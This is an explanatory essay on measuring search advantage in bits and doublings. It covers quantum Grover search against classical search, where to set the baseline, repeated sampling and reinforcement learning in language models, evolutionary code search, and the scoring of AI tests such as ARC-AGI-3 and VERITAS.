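Physical qubits are so error-prone that a long computation has to spread each logical qubit over many of them and repeatedly check for errors. In *Focus beyond quadratic speedups for error-corrected quantum advantage* (2020), Babbush, McClean and colleagues estimated that a basic logical operation would take about 170 microseconds with this protection. A classical processor does comparable work in about a third of a nanosecond.

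In their most favourable example, a query takes 17 milliseconds on the quantum computer and 33 nanoseconds on one classical core. The quantum query takes about 515,000 times as long, a handicap of 19 bits. The quantum search makes up one bit each time its number of queries doubles, so it catches up after 19 doublings, which take 2.4 hours. But classical cores are easy to add. With a thousand cores, the handicap grows to 29 bits and the quantum computer needs 100 days to catch up. With a million, it needs 280 years. For simulated annealing, a randomized optimization method whose quantum version's resource needs they had estimated in detail, catching up takes 320 days against one core, 880 years against a thousand and 880,000 years against a million.

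Making quantum operations ten times faster cuts the break-even time by a factor of a hundred. The earlier estimates assumed a resource-intensive process, called distillation, for preparing the "magic" states that many quantum operations use up. *The FLuid Allocation of Surface code Qubits (FLASQ) cost model* (2025) assumes magic state cultivation, which needs fewer resources and works when moderate accuracy is enough. The experiment in *Magic state cultivation on a superconducting quantum processor* (2025) produced states with roughly a fortieth of the error of the basic method.

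Estimates from 2026 are still discouraging for quadratic speed-ups, where a classical method needs about the square of the number of quantum steps. In *Practical advantage beyond the quadratic speedup limit with fully-quantum walks*, Incudini and Mazzola (2026) found that conventional quantum walks would take about 1,000 years to overtake the classical sampling method they are based on. Their new version, with a sixth-power speed-up, would take less than a day. *The Compendium of Super-Quadratic Computational Quantum Advantages* (2026) gives a crossover time of about 15 hours for a kind of logic puzzle with 179 variables, using some 74 million physical qubits. The new walk and the puzzle method must both be using structure in the problem, because the lower bound limits blind search to a quadratic speed-up.

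In November 2026, *A Realistic End-to-End Runtime Crossover Estimation for Quantum-Enhanced Training* again cited the finding that quadratic speed-ups are unlikely to survive error correction when the competing classical algorithm can run in parallel. *Sample-Based Quantum Diagonalization with Amplitude Amplification* (2026) expects a quadratic speed-up to cut some runs of a chemistry method from a year to a few days, but it compares two quantum methods, so error correction slows both.

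Nobody seems to have used Grover's algorithm to finish a useful search sooner than a classical computer could. *The Cost of a Real Grover Oracle* (Reeves, Sopkin and Searles, 2026) presents a complete circuit for a small but real task, recovering the random seed of a *Minecraft* world from the positions of its shipwrecks. The search covers 2^32 candidates. The part of the circuit that checks a candidate against one shipwreck uses 49,000 two-qubit gates, reduced from about 2 million. If only one candidate fitted, the search would need about 51,000 queries, or at least 2.5 billion gates. A classical computer that took 5 nanoseconds per candidate would check every candidate in about 21 seconds.

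Reeves and colleagues ran only smaller versions on real quantum computers, where one round of the algorithm raised the probability of finding a correct candidate. For comparison, Quantum.world's *The Daily · Saturday 21 November 2026* reports that the largest of Quantinuum and JPMorganChase's new error-corrected runs used 12 logical qubits and 2,132 physical two-qubit gates. IBM's *Quantum advantage through trusted quantum computation* (July 2026) describes quantum advantages in sampling and in simulating quantum systems, not in blind search.

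### Where to put zero

The zero point could stay at classical blind search, move to the best blind search that physics allows, or depend on each searcher's machine. The table compares these options for three searchers that all find a 40-bit target, giving each searcher's log speed-up over the baseline in doublings of effort.

| Searcher | Queries | Classical zero | Quantum zero | Zero for its own machine |
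|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical blind search | 2^40 | 0 | −20.3 | 0 |
| Quantum blind search | 824,000 | 20.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Clever classical search | 1,024 | 30 | 9.7 | 30 |

On a quantum baseline, log speed-up and excess bits are no longer equal, because each doubling of effort corresponds to two bits. The clever searcher saves 9.7 doublings and has 19.3 excess bits, so anyone using this baseline has to state which they are reporting.

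The simplest choice is to keep zero at classical blind search. The baseline then depends only on the total number of queries, and scores are comparable across machines. They also measure a real saving, since the quantum searcher makes about a millionth of the queries. But a high score no longer shows that the searcher had any knowledge of the problem. Grover's algorithm would score about 64 excess bits on AES-128 and on any other cipher with a 128-bit key, so the score isn't evidence of a weakness in AES.

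A quantum zero point solves this problem because, by the lower bound, only a searcher that uses structure can stay above it. But some searchers that do use structure would get no credit. Alpha-beta pruning with perfect move ordering gains two bits per doubling, so it would score about zero at any depth, even though it depends on an insight about games. The change can also reverse rankings, as it does for the earlier pair of searchers, one of which got 15 bits from 2^10 evaluations and the other 28 bits from 2^20. Choosing blind search as the baseline doesn't settle the rate at one bit per doubling, because Grover's algorithm is also blind search and gains two.

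What physics allows is also unclear. Riedinger (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Quantum Search*, derived a minimum for the energy of a quantum search multiplied by its running time. This minimum is proportional to √N, whatever the computer's design. At this limit, a machine with a 6.5-kilowatt supply could find a 128-bit key in less than a nanosecond, whereas Valsorda's attacker needs 140 trillion machines for ten years. Riedinger concluded that keys would have to be about three times as long to be as safe as they are now. But the limit assumes that a suitable test for the right key is available, and it leaves out the work of running AES inside that test. It is also too distant to be used to judge any searcher that exists today.

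Matching the baseline to the searcher's own machine gives both blind searches a score of zero and leaves the clever classical search with its 30 bits. This comes closest to measuring what a searcher adds to its hardware, but two searchers can find the same target with the same number of queries and get different scores. If the clever search ran on a quantum computer and made the same 1,024 queries, its log speed-up would fall from 30 to 9.7, so moving it to a less capable computer could raise its score. This baseline also requires a decision about what counts as part of the machine, as with AlphaZero's TPUs.

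For now, the choice matters mainly when effort is measured in queries. When effort is measured in time or money, the three zero points nearly coincide, because classical blind search is still the best blind search anyone can run at a useful scale. They will separate if quantum computers become fast and cheap enough to outperform classical blind search, but the estimates for AES suggest that this is a long way off.

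## Whether a trained model's guesses count as blind

Suppose someone asks a language model the same question a thousand times and runs every answer through a checker. In one sense this is blind search, because no answer affects the next. But training has made the model far more likely to produce some texts than others, so each guess already reflects a great deal of knowledge.

Whether that knowledge counts towards the score depends on where zero is set. Suppose a question has a single correct answer, 100 tokens long, and a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. Picking tokens uniformly at random produces the answer once in 10^500 tries, so the answer is a 1,661-bit target. Suppose also that a base model, which has only learned to predict text, produces the answer once in 1,024 samples. After further training it does so once in 128, and a search method built on the trained model finds the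 answer with as much work as drawing 32 samples.

| Searcher | Samples needed | Bits above uniform guessing | Bits above the base model | Bits above the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform guessing | 2^1,661 | 0 | −1,651 | −1,654 |
| Base model | 2^10 | 1,651 | 0 | −3 |
| Trained model | 2^7 | 1,654 | 3 | 0 |
| Trained model with search method | 2^5 | 1,656 | 5 | 2 |

If zero is set at uniform guessing, the score measures the combined effect of training and search, and the first stage of training accounts for nearly all of it. If zero is set at the base model's own sampling, the score measures what the further training and the search method add. If zero is set at the trained model's sampling, the score measures the effect of the search method alone. The gaps between the rows are the same in every column, so the scores don't contradict each other. Achille and Soatto's speed-up,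 which compares a solver with itself before it had the data, is one such gap.

Both zero points have a drawback. If the zero is uniform guessing, the three bits from a new training method are hard to notice beside the other 1,651, and the total depends mostly on how long the answer is. If the zero is the model's own sampling, a model that always gives the right answer on the first try scores zero.

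### What repeated sampling gains

If a model solves a problem with probability p per sample, then k samples all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. If p is 1 in 100, the chance that 1,000 samples all fail is about 4 in 100,000.

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) tested how far this goes in practice by measuring coverage, the share of problems that at least one sample solves. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 fixed 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time fixed 43%. On programming-contest problems, the small model Gemma-2B's coverage rose from 0.02% with one sample to 7.1% with 10,000. But eight models from the Pythia family solved none of the contest problems in 10,000 samples, probably because they had seen less code in training. Ten thousand samples are only 13.3 doublings from a single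 sample, and the Pythia models evidently needed more than that to solve these problems.

These gains rely on a checker that recognizes a correct answer. On competition maths, 100 samples from Llama-3-8B-Instruct contained a correct answer for 82.9% of problems, and 10,000 samples contained one for 98.44%. When a majority vote or a reward model had to pick the answer, the best improvement over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

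Coverage of a whole test also rises more slowly than the formula for one problem suggests. Suppose the problems' success rates, p, are spread evenly between 0 and 1. After k samples, the average of (1 − p)^k is 1/(k + 1), so 99 samples leave 1% of the problems unsolved and 999 samples leave 0.1%. The unsolved share follows a power law, even though the chance of failing on any one problem falls exponentially, because the easy problems are solved early and the remaining failures come from problems with a tiny p.

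Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, worked out when the average failure rate follows a power law even though the failure rate on each problem falls exponentially. Let p be the chance that one sample solves a problem, and k the number of samples. If the density of problems near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1), the average failure rate falls as k^−b for large k. They also proved that, under mild conditions, a power law in the average implies this density of very hard problems. Pythia's results on 128 maths problems fit this account, with an exponential fall on each problem and a power law in the average. Extra samples help less when b is small. With b at 0.25, halving the average failure rate takes 16 times as many samples.

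A problem with success rate p takes about log2(1/p) doublings of the sample count to solve. A graph of coverage against doublings therefore shows how many problems lie at each distance, in bits, from the model's own zero. Brown and colleagues found that the curves for models from the same family are S-shaped and similarly steep, but shifted sideways. If one curve lies three doublings to the left of another, the stronger model needs an eighth of the samples for the same coverage.

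The choice of unit can reverse the ranking here too. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 fixed 29.6% of the software faults in five attempts, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 26.7% in one. Claude was ahead by at most 2.3 doublings when measured in samples, but DeepSeek was ahead by at least 2.2 when measured in money, because its five attempts cost less than a quarter as much as Claude's one.

### What reinforcement learning adds

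In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, as in repeated sampling, a model writes several answers to each problem and a program checks them. Training then makes the successful answers more likely. Developers had credited this method with giving models new reasoning abilities. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether it does this or only helps models reach correct answers in fewer samples.

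Researchers compared trained models with their base models on maths, programming and visual reasoning, giving both the same number of samples, up to 1,024 per problem. They measured pass@k, the share of problems solved by at least one of k samples. The trained models solved more problems when k was small. As k rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and usually overtook them. On the maths test Minerva, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9% ahead at 128 samples. On the 2024 AIME, a competition with 30 problems, one base model solved 23 with enough samples. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved.

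A model can reach a correct number by faulty reasoning, and is more likely to do so when it is sampled many times. Yue and colleagues therefore read the successful answers to the hardest problems. On a set of school maths problems, the base model gave at least one soundly reasoned answer to 24 of the 25 hardest it solved, and the trained model did so for 23 of 25. They concluded that the trained model's abilities come from the base model and don't go beyond it.

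Their results for one base model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 821 held-out hard maths problems can be converted into doublings. The table gives the scores at several points in training with GRPO, a common algorithm. The numbers of base-model samples are estimates from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves, fitted to the base model's scores at 1 and 256 samples.

| Training steps | Solved with 1 sample | Base samples for the same score | Doublings saved | Solved with 256 samples | Base samples for the same score | Doublings saved |
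|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 1 | 0 | 69.1% | 256 | 0 |
| 150 | 25.1% | 4.2 | 2.1 | 68.3% | 230 | −0.2 |
| 300 | 27.1% | 4.9 | 2.3 | 66.6% | 180 | −0.5 |
| 450 | 28.3% | 5.4 | 2.4 | 63.9% | 130 | −1.0 |

Training gains more than two doublings for someone who draws one sample but loses up to one doubling for someone who draws 256, and the loss grows as training continues. The loss doesn't always occur. Yue and colleagues also trained the model with six different algorithms, and on an easier maths test all six versions scored slightly higher than the base model at 256 samples (96.4% to 97.4%, against 96.2%).

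The saving does not count the work of training. Each training step used 1,024 samples, so 150 steps used about 154,000. At roughly three samples saved per problem, the model saves as many samples as training used only after about 50,000 problems, even if we ignore the computation that updates the model.

Several replies followed. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) replicated the pattern in two smaller Qwen models. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) granted that a mere shift in probabilities would explain why base models catch up, but argued instead that the training does encourage correct reasoning.

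*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed individual problems through training. Some problems that the model could not solve in 256 samples became solvable, others stopped being solvable, and the losses increasingly cancelled the gains. When the training used only problems with no successes in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on both tests. It could fall when the training used problems that the model already solved often. On this account, the decline comes from too much training on easy problems, and the overall pass@256 score hides gains on individual problems.

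*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) raised both pass@1 and pass@256 for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek base models by adding guidance from a teacher on problems near or beyond the base model's limit. This is compatible with the 2025 findings of Yue and colleagues, who also found that learning from a stronger model's answers raises the whole pass@k curve. The extra bits then come from the teacher. According to a survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), the emerging consensus is that reinforcement learning sharpens what the base model can already do and may unlock new behaviour on problems just beyond its reach.

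Part of this dispute comes from the cut-off at 256 samples. Suppose training raises the success rate on a problem from one in 10,000 to one in 100. The chance of solving it within 256 samples rises from 2.5% to 92%, which looks like a new ability. But the success rate has doubled about 6.6 times, the same kind of gain as going from one in 100 to nearly certain. Yue and colleagues acknowledged that even uniform guessing would solve every problem with unlimited samples, so a limit on what a model can solve by sampling normally applies only for a given number of samples. Their own settings are an exception, because they drop the least likely tokens at each step and so make some answers impossible at any number of samples.

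### Search methods against plain sampling

In evolutionary code search, the model's own sampling is a natural zero point. A language model writes programs, a scorer rates them, and the model then receives some of the better ones to improve. The best-known system, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, has found new mathematical constructions. Researchers measure what the evolution adds by comparing it with independent samples from the same model.

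In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) gave each method $20 per problem on nine problems from the AlphaEvolve work. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve, an open-source evolutionary system, on four of the nine. A simple variant that shows the model a random selection of its earlier working programs matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six. They could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so some of these results may be due to luck.

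The prompt and the statement of the problem mattered at least as much as the search method. ShinkaEvolve found the best known circle packing in all three runs with expert hints in the prompt, but in only one of three without them. On another problem, where lower scores are better, every method reached 0.3521. After Gideoni and colleagues restated the problem so that the programs searched a wider class of functions, every method reached 0.3482. A model's own sampling is therefore a fair zero point only if it gets the same prompt and searches the same space as the method compared with it.

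Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, compared evolutionary search with independent sampling using the same number of tokens for each. Earlier comparisons had allowed one independent sample for each program that evolution proposed. But an evolutionary prompt includes earlier programs, so each proposal used about six times as many tokens as an independent sample. Oved and colleagues replayed 600 logged runs, covering three evolutionary methods on five tasks. With equal tokens, evolution led by 5% or less in 11 of the 15 pairings of method and task, and sampling narrowly won one. In the other three, all on the Heilbronn triangle problem, a geometry puzzle, evolution led by 23% to 28%.

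They also reran the winning programs. In a task that required scheduling 300 transactions, one evolutionary method had appeared to score five times as high as sampling. Its best program had scheduled only three transactions, and the scorer did not detect the omission. Excluding such programs reduced the lead to 2%.

Oved and colleagues concluded that the advantage of evolution largely vanishes. That is true of the scores, but if more sampling barely helps, closing even a small gap can take many more samples. They reported how much the last doubling of samples improved the best score on each task. If later doublings helped equally, that improvement and the size of the gap would determine how many more samples are needed to catch up.

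| Task | Evolution's lead in score | Gain from the last doubling of samples | Doublings needed to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn triangle | 23% to 28% | 1.37% | 15 to 18 |
| Transaction scheduling | 2% to 4% | 0.44% | 5 to 9 |
| Broadcast planning | −1% to 5% | 3.63% | −0.3 to 1.4 |
| Language-model scheduling | about 0% | 0.38% | about 0 |
| Circle packing | 1% to 4% | 0.00% | too many to estimate |

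Later doublings usually help less, so the larger figures are probably too low. If the zero point is the model's own sampling, evolution has at least 15 excess bits on the Heilbronn problem and several on transaction scheduling, even though its lead in score on transaction scheduling looks negligible. It adds almost nothing on language-model scheduling.

Such scores also change with the budget. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) varied both the number of separate runs and their length. On one task, the method that looked worst with a single run was best with forty.

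### Tests designed around brute force

Designers of some AI tests try not to reward brute force. The ARC-AGI series consists of puzzles that people find easy without special knowledge. In the first version, the solver must infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by trying combinations of hand-written operations until one fitted the examples.

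The third version, which the ARC Prize Foundation describes in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), consists of small games without instructions. A player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. The score for each completed level is

score = (human actions / AI's actions)²,

where the human figure comes from one of the better first-time players, and a cap limits the reward for beating it. Each doubling of the actions divides the score by four. An AI that takes ten times as many actions as the human would get 1%, though in official tests the Foundation stops it at five times the human median.

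The Foundation says that this scoring penalizes brute force, but the scoring uses a person as its baseline rather than a blind searcher. The developers used random play only to filter the levels. They aimed to reject any level that random play would win more than once in 10,000 attempts, although the opening levels can be easier. On a level that meets this limit, winning on the first attempt saves at least 13 doublings of random attempts.

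The score counts only actions in the game. As *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes, internal computation is not penalized. An AI that had worked out the rules could search millions of plans by brute force before each move and get full marks. The Foundation's leaderboard shows the cost of each run alongside the score but does not combine the two.

The Foundation also tries to exclude knowledge that people put in by hand. In its tests, a purpose-built program around Claude Opus 4.6 raised the model's score on one game from 0% to 97.1%, but left it at 0% on another. The official leaderboard therefore leaves out systems prepared specially for these games. Its scores still reflect a model's general training, so they measure neither the whole system's knowledge nor the search method alone.

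In *TsuGO*, Bai, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested models on life-and-death problems from Go, in which a player has to find the move that saves or kills a group of stones. They turned each model's written reasoning into a tree of the moves it considered and gave the model a search efficiency score out of 100. Half the score depends on how little of the tree follows wrong first moves, and half on how early the correct move appears. For comparison, they ran Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which had no trained guidance and judged moves by playing them out, and KataGo, a strong Go program guided by a neural network.

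On the hardest problems in the main test, with no list of candidate moves, the two ways of scoring disagree.

| Searcher | Correct answers | Search efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| MCTS | 1% | 13.4 |
| Eight language models | 1.8% to 7.2% | 1.7 to 10.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19% | 15.4 |
| KataGo | about 42% | 41.5 |

These language models date from 2025 and early 2026, so the figures are more useful for judging the measure than for judging current AI. All nine models solved more problems than MCTS, yet eight had lower search efficiency. This is probably because MCTS tries so many moves that the right one is nearly always among them, whereas the models often never considered it. The scale also has no fixed zero. When the test offered four candidate moves, MCTS scored between 31 and 36, about as much as most of the language models. MCTS isn't fully blind either, since it gives more trials to moves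 that did well in earlier ones.

*Breaking the Evaluation Paradox* (Wu, Wen and colleagues, 2026, in the *Findings* of the Association for Computational Linguistics) presents VERITAS, a test in which brute force is the right method. In one simple task, the AI is given a hash and has to find which of the models Google has published on a certain website has a name with that hash. A hash is a scrambled code that is easy to compute from a name but gives no clue to the name, so a search engine can't help. The AI has to collect the names and test each one.

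With N names and one target, an AI that tests T of them succeeds with probability T/N. If it has to find k targets, the probability is about (T/N)^k, so an AI that tests half the list finds all four of four targets in about 1 of 16 attempts. Nobody can have excess bits within the list, because the hash leaves no pattern to use. VERITAS therefore measures whether an AI can carry out a blind search completely, which takes skill when the names are scattered over many web pages.

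Four of the nine models that Wu and colleagues tested did better on the hard tasks than on the medium ones. Wu and colleagues had expected the opposite because the hard tasks have more candidates, but the difficulty of collecting candidates evidently depends on more than their number. The medium tasks combine seven separate searches, and the hard ones require finding details such as the code that identifies a version of a program.
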